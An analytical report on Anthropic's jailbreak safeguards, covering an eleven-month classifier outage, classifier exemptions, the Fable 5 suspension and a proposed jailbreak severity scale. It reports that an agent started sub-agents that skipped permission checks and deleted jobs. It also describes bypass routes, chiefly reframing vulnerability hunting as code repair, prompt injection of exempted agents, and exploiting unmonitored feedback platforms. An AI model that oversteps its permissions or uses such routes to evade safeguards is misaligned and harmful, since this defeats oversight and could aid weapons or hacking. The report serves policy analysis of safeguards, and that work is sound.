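In February 2026, nine months after the launch, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak against its classifiers that people could find by searching the internet. This is good evidence that such jailbreaks were rare, since Anthropic and the firms it hires can run the same searches as an attacker. It also fits the company's 2025 forecast that they would rarely be available.

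The evidence about secret jailbreaks is much weaker. Threat-intelligence firms that search the deep and dark web for Anthropic found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, but the company acknowledged it was hard to tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the right places.

Anthropic learned of some jailbreaks through its bug bounty and outside red-teamers. By February it had fixed all but the most recent, but it admitted the repairs had taken longer than it hoped. In May 2025 it had expected to fix many weaknesses in one to ten days. It did not publish the repair times, so outsiders cannot tell whether a typical fix took 12 days or 60.

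A slow repair does little harm if only Anthropic and a bounty hunter under a non-disclosure agreement know about the jailbreak. But someone else could find the same weakness before Anthropic fixes it. To know whether that has happened, Anthropic has to be able to detect people using the weakness.

Offline monitoring could have helped with this, but by February Anthropic had made it a lower priority. In its non-binding plans of October 2024, Anthropic had listed it as one of four layers of defence and intended to use the results to update the real-time classifiers.

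The policy mentions background monitoring only as an example, so the change did not violate it. But the change made Anthropic more dependent on people reporting what they find, which attackers do not do.

Those people may also miss a lot. In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz noted that the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubted that even the institute was near the limit of what was possible. If so, a month in which the bug bounty turns up no jailbreaks is weak evidence that none exist.

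By August, Anthropic was paying more attention to patterns of use over time. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company was moving towards keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none. It reasoned that a weapons project may consist of requests that each look harmless. It had already caught several attackers who were using stolen accounts or keys, and had done so only by looking across many requests. Those attackers were targeting customers' own systems rather than seeking help with weapons, but the cases suggest this kind of monitoring can be useful.

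### Users who do not face the classifiers

When Anthropic exempted trusted users from the classifiers, the policy required it to show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance".

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 classifier exemptions. A few hundred other users also had exemptions. Anthropic did not require classifiers for Claude Gov, which runs on isolated government networks and is for people with US Secret or Top Secret clearances. It set no limit on the number of authorised users and noted that millions of people hold such clearances.

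Anthropic tightened the process in November 2025. Until then, it had exempted large organisations as a whole. It now exempts only those employees who can show they need an exemption. It also began to assess whether an organisation's own activities could substantially increase the risk of harm.

Vetting and classifiers work in different ways, so it is hard to show that vetting gives equivalent assurance. Suppose that one in a million ordinary users wants to build a biological weapon, and that the classifiers stop 95 per cent of them. To match that protection without classifiers, vetting would have to leave no more than one such person in every 20 million exempted users, a rate too low for anyone to measure.

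The total risk may still be small because few users are exempted. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, a group of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one. But an exempted scientist who wanted a weapon would probably be far more capable than a novice.

An attacker could also steal an exempted customer's access key and avoid the vetting. Anthropic called the misuse of exemptions "unlikely" in 2025 and "unlikely, though not implausible" in February 2026, when it also said it expected to grant more exemptions over time.

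The August report also considered prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions. An exempted agent with broad internet access might then work on a weapon for someone Anthropic had never vetted. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considered this extremely unlikely, partly because criminals already have a financial reason to hijack agents for ordinary work and no large scheme of that kind seems to have succeeded. This is decent evidence against large-scale hijacking, but it doesn't rule out a careful attack on a single agent.

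### Eleven months without blocking classifiers

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use this human feedback to improve the models. Anthropic hires many of these people through outside vendors. In August 2026 it disclosed that its biological classifiers had not blocked anything on its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026.

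According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a single Anthropic setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off blocking and was applied to the feedback traffic. It also turned off logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no warnings reached the people who might have investigated. The transcripts still existed, but someone would have had to suspect a problem and go back to read them.

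Anthropic's other checks also missed the gap. In May 2025 the company promised to keep an inventory of the places where its models ran and to check whether it could still provide the safeguards there. By February 2026 it was regularly sending identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to confirm that all three blocked the same content. If those prompts did not carry the internal flag, they could not have revealed what the flag did. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

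The vendors vetted the workers, but Anthropic wrote that screening at many vendors could not have stopped even the attackers in its more basic threat model, which covers known weapons. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. A red-teaming job would have been ideal, because the attacker could have asked dangerous questions without raising suspicion.

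In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release, without classifiers to block biological questions.

Anthropic learned about the access from a tip from outside the company, after it had been open for several weeks. Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Mowshowitz agreed that biological misuse was unlikely and was more worried that someone might have used the model's answers to train another model.

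### What could the later review have found?

To find out whether anyone had exploited the eleven-month gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during that period. The Next Web reported that Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Red-teaming produced 378 of the remaining 440, leaving 62 that came from neither source.

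Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is probably right. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, and an attacker would have had to discover that the classifiers were off when Anthropic didn't know. But the review had a serious weakness, because a red-teaming job would have been an attacker's best cover and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 had belonged to a real attacker, staff would have had only about an 8 per cent chance of reading it. Even then, they might not have noticed, because red-teamers are supposed to ask the questions an attacker would ask.

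The length of the conversations is only partly reassuring. Workers averaged about 2,660 exchanges each over the eleven months, so one who needed dozens of answers could have spread them over many short conversations. Checking for harmful messages could also miss a project made up of harmless-looking questions. Anthropic hopes to address this problem by keeping data for 30 days.

Anthropic has missed an incident in this kind of search before. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents. Staff later came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed while they were gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). The feedback review is less likely to have missed a whole set, because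 it covered every human message, but it still relied on Sonnet 5 to identify the dangerous ones.

A clean review is reassuring only to the extent that it was likely to catch misuse. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance that somebody had exploited the gap. Finding nothing lowers that probability to about 0.5 per cent if the review had a 90 per cent chance of catching the misuse, but only to about 4 per cent if it had a 20 per cent chance. The system did not record flags from this traffic before April 2026, so the lack of warnings until then was no evidence of safety.

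### Why the risk rating changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it went back and changed that rating to "low".

Anthropic raised the rating even though it had found no misuse, because the rating describes how much harm the models might have contributed to, and the company now knew that its protection had been weaker than it believed. Anthropic also thought the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Mowshowitz considered this the right thing to worry about. He wrote that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there was a good chance that they had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

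The August report includes another example of a protection that was missing where AI use was not monitored. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. Anthropic found out only when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, apparently by mistake.

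Although this incident did not involve weapons, it suggests that the feedback gap was not a one-off. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of advanced agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### The gap by Anthropic's own measure

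By the measure Anthropic set in May 2025, a classifier outage is similar to a period with a public universal jailbreak, but worse. Anthropic forecast that such jailbreaks would be public on at most one day in five to ten, or about 33 to 67 days in eleven months. The gap lasted all eleven months, or roughly 335 days, which is five to ten times as long.

This comparison overstates the danger, because only the feedback workers could use this gap, while anyone with a search engine can use a public jailbreak. The models were also still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but that training would not have been much of an obstacle, because widely known jailbreaks can usually defeat it when there are no classifiers.

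In other ways, the gap was worse than a public jailbreak. A jailbreak that gets past classifiers usually makes the answers less useful, and using one risks triggering a warning. A feedback worker had no classifiers to get past and could not trigger a warning. The gap was also open continuously, so an attacker who needed months of help would not have had to wait for access to return.

Anthropic's forecast about public jailbreaks therefore seems to have been correct, but its expectation that outages would be rare was badly wrong for this part of its system.

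### Is it the classifier or the company that must be robust?

Anthropic could argue that the gap is not evidence about whether its classifiers were robust, since nobody defeated them. It could add that the red-teaming criterion covers only "generally accessible systems", and that a platform for hired workers is not one.

But the main sentence of the standard is about the company, since it required Anthropic to evaluate whether its measures "make us robust" to persistent attempts at misuse. The remediation criterion refers to "the overall system" and covers "other attack pathways" as well as jailbreaks. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it would recognise jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. This broader reading makes more sense, because a dangerous answer is equally useful to an attacker who got it with a clever prompt and to one who got it by applying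 for a job.

The safeguards most clearly failed the criterion for trusted users. The feedback workers had a version of the system with reduced safeguards, although nobody at Anthropic had decided that they should. They outnumbered the life sciences company's exemptions by about five to one. According to Anthropic, many of the vendors that vetted these workers could not have stopped even a basic attacker, so their vetting did not provide equivalent assurance.

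The standard remained in force until 24 February 2026, so it applied for about nine of the eleven months. By the policy's wording, Anthropic did not meet the standard during that time, although it believed it had.

The verdict is less certain under Anthropic's own interpretation, which required significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. An attacker would have needed time to get hired by a vendor and would not have known in advance that the classifiers were off. These are real obstacles, but Anthropic did not intend the second, and it would have disappeared as soon as a worker noticed that the model was answering dangerous questions.

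None of this shows that Anthropic's safeguards were worse than its competitors'. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it, partly to encourage other developers to look for the same problem. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable.

The only public evidence that the gap did no harm is still Anthropic's own statement. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of its Risk Reports, but the trust did not request one for the August report. An outside reviewer could start with the 348 red-teaming transcripts that Anthropic's staff did not sample.

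## Should a narrow jailbreak count? The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, researchers found a way past working classifiers. Anthropic considered the bypass almost harmless, but every customer lost access to Claude Fable 5 about a day after the US government heard of it. By contrast, no customer lost access to a model when Anthropic's biological classifiers blocked nothing on one large stream of traffic for eleven months.

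The government acted under export law, not under the ASL-3 standard in Anthropic's policy. The dispute concerned hacking, while the ASL-3 safeguards dealt with CBRN weapons, and Anthropic had replaced "robust to persistent attempts" in February. But the two sides were arguing about whether safeguards have failed if someone gets past them for one narrow task, a question the policy had left open.

### From release to suspension and back

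Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to everyone and has classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

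On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe.

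Anthropic left the models up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. The firm called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

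The decision was quick partly because few people had to agree to it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June the department let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that DW described.

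The less guarded model came back first, which is odd if the problem was a jailbreak. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick justified both decisions by an evaluation of "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means a product reaching people who should not have it. A short list of approved users lowers that risk even if the model's safeguards are weak, so the government seems to have cared at least as much about who could use the models as about how well the classifiers worked.

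### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, has given the fullest outside account of Amazon's report. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

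A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses, as Kahn (2026) noted in *‘Fix this code’*. Moussouris did not think this made the behaviour a jailbreak. Defenders find, fix and test all day, and she considered help with this work the most valuable thing an AI model can offer them. She also argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because a model that would not look for flaws would be worse at repairing software.

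According to an Atlantic article that Willison quoted, Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, and has said that Anthropic is not paying her. Still, Anthropic chose her as its reviewer, and she was apparently the only outside expert who had read the report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. Their letter is useful evidence of what other AI models can do, but weak evidence of what Fable 5 did.

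Anthropic's account changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), from the night of the suspension, described a demonstration that found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

This addition makes it harder to accept Anthropic's claim that the technique involves only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Fixing known flaws counts as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find counts as low-risk. Developing exploits counts as high-risk, and Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block it.

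Anthropic's better defence is that the exploit added nothing to what other models could already do. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Someone with access to any of these models would have gained very little from getting past Fable 5's safeguards in this way.

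### What an easy test leaves open

According to Fortune (2026), officials heard this argument on the day of the suspension but still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

They may have had a point despite Anthropic's comparison, because a strong model and a weak one will perform equally well on an easy test. Amazon's researchers worked with known and planted flaws, so their results cannot show what the same request would have produced on difficult code that nobody had examined. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with classifiers added. If a plain request for repairs got past the classifiers on easy code, it might also have done so on hard code, where Fable 5 could have found flaws that Kimi could not.

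Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". This is accurate for the reported results, but the company did not describe trying the technique on harder targets. The government's case is weaker. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence, and officials publicly asserted the danger without demonstrating it. A test on harder code could have settled much of the dispute, and it would have been reasonable to run one before cutting off a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

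Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports a worry that the models' hacking abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

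On this account, Anthropic failed by refusing to act on the jailbreak. The remediation criterion in its old policy also required it to fix problems promptly. But the deadline was only 90 minutes. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that building and evaluating a new biological classifier took at least that long, not counting deployment. If a cyber classifier takes about as long, Anthropic could have met the deadline only by withdrawing the models. With hindsight, a voluntary pause over the weekend would have hurt Anthropic much less than losing Fable 5 until July.

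Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is true of a standard that forbids any bypass, because every safeguard in use has some. But by Sacks's account, officials wanted Anthropic to fix one bypass it knew about. A developer can do that, as Anthropic later did, if it is willing to block more harmless requests.

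### How narrow is "narrow"?

Anthropic also argued that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours red-teaming it before launch. If so, Fable 5 was an exception to the UK institute's earlier record of finding one in every system it tested.

But CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) cites the Fable 5 model card, in which Anthropic disclosed that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic evidently did not count this as universal. A jailbreak that works throughout an agent's task could be much more useful to a hacker than Amazon's. "Non-universal" therefore covers a wide range of severity, and the absence of a universal jailbreak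 is less reassuring than it sounds.

According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought highly of both the original safeguards and the new ones. Its reported praise for the original safeguards is more interesting because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed controls on a model with those safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* said that CAISI had verified the 99 per cent figure for the new classifier, but Anthropic had not said this.

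*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) summarises FAR.AI's July comparison of leading models, which also favoured Fable 5. But that test came after the new classifier was introduced, so it can't show how strong the safeguards were on 12 June.

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

A classifier needs a threshold between clearly safe requests and clearly dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold cautiously, so the classifier also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range of probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

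Attackers have to get through the margin before they reach anything dangerous. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets a user only into the margin, and distinguishes it from narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks, which unblock dangerous behaviour. It considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor.

A minor jailbreak may do little harm. Suppose, for illustration, that users send a million security-related requests, 100 of which are harmful. With a thin margin, the classifier blocks 90 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 50,000 harmless ones. The wider margin blocks an extra 49,009 requests, only nine of them harmful. A jailbreak that got all of these extra requests through would mostly help people who should have been given an answer.

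However, attackers do not pick their requests at random. Somebody who goes to the trouble of a jailbreak may want exactly the kind of answer that those nine requests sought. A request in the margin is "very unlikely to be harmful" in ordinary traffic, but that may not be true when it comes from someone trying to get past the classifier. For these people, the argument has to be instead that they could get the answers in the margin from other models.

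The margin also makes it misleading to count bypasses. Getting a model to find simple bugs counts as a jailbreak if a cautious developer has blocked such requests, but not if the developer blocks only the worst ones. Anthropic said other public models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report without any bypass. A rule that treats every bypass as a failure would therefore reward developers for blocking less.

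The safety margin also causes harmless requests to be blocked. The security professionals' open letter described Fable 5's original protections as so aggressive that they were a source of humour on launch day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been right, though wrong if she meant that no classifier could block the technique.

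It is unclear whether the fix improved safety much. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. On the code that Amazon used, an attacker would lose very little. The new classifier is worthwhile mainly if the technique would have got more out of Fable 5 on harder code, a possibility that Anthropic played down.

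### A severity scale from 0 to 4

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that developers and governments need a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

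The CJS scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
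| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

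The scores add up to a rating of CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

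The axes separate two kinds of skill that "robust to persistent attempts" did not distinguish. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using AI models. A jailbreak that would greatly help a professional hacker, but that only a highly skilled prompter can operate, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

Anthropic may use its judgement to raise a rating but never to lower it below the calculated level. It gives three reasons for raising one: a single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix will be available soon; or the jailbreak is materially worse when combined with other open findings.

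The raise-only rule stops a company from lowering an inconvenient rating, but the company can still choose lenient scores to begin with. Amazon's finding shows how much the rating can depend on one score, the capability gain. If the gain was zero, as Anthropic's tests on other models suggest, the finding is CJS-0. If the same request would have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model could find, the finding might be near the top of the scale. The other three scores could be high too, because the technique was simple, needed little skill and would presumably have worked on many programs. The parties could therefore have agreed on the whole framework in June and still disagreed about the rating.

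The raise-only rule might even have helped the government. If Moussouris was right that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, an official could have cited the lack of a near-term fix as a reason to raise the rating. This assumes that the rule applies to findings that start at zero, which is unclear from the draft.

### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. At that time, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would rate as severe because it would give attackers a large capability gain. Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

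This makes sense for Log4Shell, since defenders have had years to patch it, but less sense when the comparison changes only because another company has released a poorly guarded model. Suppose five companies' models can all write the same dangerous exploit after a widely known jailbreak. Each company can point to the other four and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0, although attackers would lose the exploit if all five fixed theirs. Anthropic avoided this problem in its 2025 reading of the ASL-3 standard by comparing its models with the tools of 2023. A moving baseline helps a company decide what to fix first because it measures how much that company's jailbreak adds to the danger, but it is a poor measure of whether the industry's models are safe.

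### Could the scale decide whether a model stays available?

Anthropic proposed to use the ratings to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also promised that a team would monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It did not name a rating at which it would withdraw a model, so even if everybody had agreed on a score in June, they could not have used the scale to decide whether Fable 5 should stay online.

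A rating also describes only one jailbreak, but a deployment decision depends on all of them, including unreported ones. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, six separate open jailbreaks at CJS-2 would be worse than one at CJS-3, but the scale doesn't combine ratings into a total. It also doesn't measure how long a jailbreak stays open or how likely the developer is to notice someone using it, which could matter more than the severity of any one jailbreak.

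Experience with CVSS suggests that people will use the ratings for deployment decisions anyway. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the US government for years set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, which do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Its cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with one that takes such facts into account. The newsletter expects jailbreak scores to have the same weakness. The draft scale would give the same rating to a jailbreak whether it affects a customer service chatbot or an agent with access to live infrastructure, although the risks are very different.

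Its other objection is that the companies whose models are scored would own the scoring system. It favours an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author discloses being a founding member of that project, which is a reason for some caution. The objection is still sound, because the capability gain score decides whether a jailbreak counts at all, and the developer benefits most if that score is zero.

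CNAS proposed a different arrangement four days before the controls ended. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, and judge it on four axes: universality, depth, what it unlocks and how far it has spread. Depth means whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Anthropic's scale has no such axis, though one would have distinguished the UK institute's first jailbreak of Fable 5 from the extended version. CNAS also links severity to a range of responses, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access, but doesn't say how severe a jailbreak must be for each. It acknowledges that the process would only inform the government's decision.

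Any scale also depends on people reporting what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Kahn found it unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic about its findings. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which should help with that model.

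The idea has spread beyond Anthropic's draft. In November the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared system should make it harder for one company to choose a flattering method. But the objection about ownership remains, because the forum's members build the models that the system would rate.

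## How is the same requirement worded in later policies, at other developers and in regulation?

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it split the old requirement into a recommendation to the whole industry about how much protection is enough and a plan for Anthropic itself. The plan lists protections the company will keep but does not guarantee that they will be enough. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still the latest in mid-November.

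OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU each word the requirement differently. All ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but none states how much effort the safeguards must withstand.

### What Anthropic recommends to the industry

Anthropic's recommendation closest to "robust to persistent attempts" applies once AI can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks a developer should then make "a strong argument" that neither its products nor theft of its model's weights will make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require restrictions on the model, quick detection of misuse, or both, along with "a strong case that these measures are difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

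The new test is about what people become more likely to do, whereas "robust" described the safeguards themselves. This is close to the outcome reading, on which a bypass matters only if it materially raises the expected harm. Under the new test, a jailbreak that gives a weapon-maker nothing useful clearly doesn't count. But the new test is harder for outsiders to check, because they can attack a safeguard to see whether it holds but can't observe how likely a small team is to cause a catastrophe.

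The later wording omits "persistent attempts", and the nearest replacement is "reliably, sustainably". The old phrase described how attackers behave, whereas the new one describes how well their bypass works. Suppose one jailbreak works on nine questions out of ten but the developer blocks it after three days, and another works for a year but only on one question in 20. A developer could argue that neither counts against its safeguards, because the first isn't sustainable and the second isn't reliable. Yet an attacker with 40 prepared questions could get most of the answers from the first jailbreak before the developer blocked it. The main sentence of the recommendation should still cover this case, because those answers might make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

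The recommendation also specifies the kind of attacker, which the old deployment standard never did. It limits the size of the team but not its members' skill, so three virologists would count as a relatively small team, as would two novices with a professional jailbreaker. Anthropic may not have meant to include the virologists, since the threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. When it introduced the new policy, Anthropic described the old ASL-3 standard as primarily about attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise", but the 2024 policy did not include that description.

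Two changes narrow the scope. The threshold no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons, and the recommendation is limited to theft and to harm through "product surfaces". Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic distinguishes product surfaces from less restricted internal tools, but it is unclear whether a human feedback platform used by hired workers is a product surface. If the platforms that ran for eleven months without blocking classifiers count as internal tools, a similar gap would fall outside this recommendation.

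The supporting requirements are looser too. The old policy required Anthropic to satisfy seven criteria, including defence in depth. The new policy lists what a strong argument "will likely require", and the "and/or" between restricting the model and detecting misuse lets a developer rely on either. In principle, a company whose model answers almost anything could still make the argument if its monitoring were excellent.

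### What Anthropic promises to do itself

For known weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, vetting of exempted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. Anthropic may change the specifics as long as the measures remain at least as robust. It expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

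An adaptive attacker is more or less a persistent one. Anthropic made resisting such attackers a condition of release in 2024, but now cites them as the reason it cannot promise to meet the standard.

Anthropic justified the split as a response to a collective action problem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

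This is a serious argument for the higher levels, where one company may be unable to achieve some protections alone. It is much weaker for ASL-3, because Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards unilaterally and at reasonable cost. If so, other companies' behaviour is not a good reason to turn that standard into a recommendation. The uncertainty about adaptive attackers is a better reason, but Anthropic faced the same uncertainty when it made the original commitment.

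The promise about classifiers sets a useful minimum, but that minimum doesn't rise as models improve. If a new model can help an attacker twice as much as its predecessor, Anthropic would keep its promise by using equally robust classifiers, but the risk would be higher than before.

The policy also lets Anthropic depart from the descriptions of protections in its Risk Reports. It must either keep to a description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", and it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Under this rule, the failure on the feedback platforms looks more like a deviation to report than a breach of the standard. Readers get more information this way, but the consequences for the company are smaller if a protection fails.

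The gap between the plan and the recommendation is wider for novel weapons. This threshold concerns AI that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international universities. Anthropic recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". It plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes for this threat, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to it.

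Anthropic wrote that it expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons, but it did not say the same about novel ones. The omission matters because Anthropic has already judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Protections that Anthropic designed mainly to stop novices may fall well short of what it thinks the industry needs.

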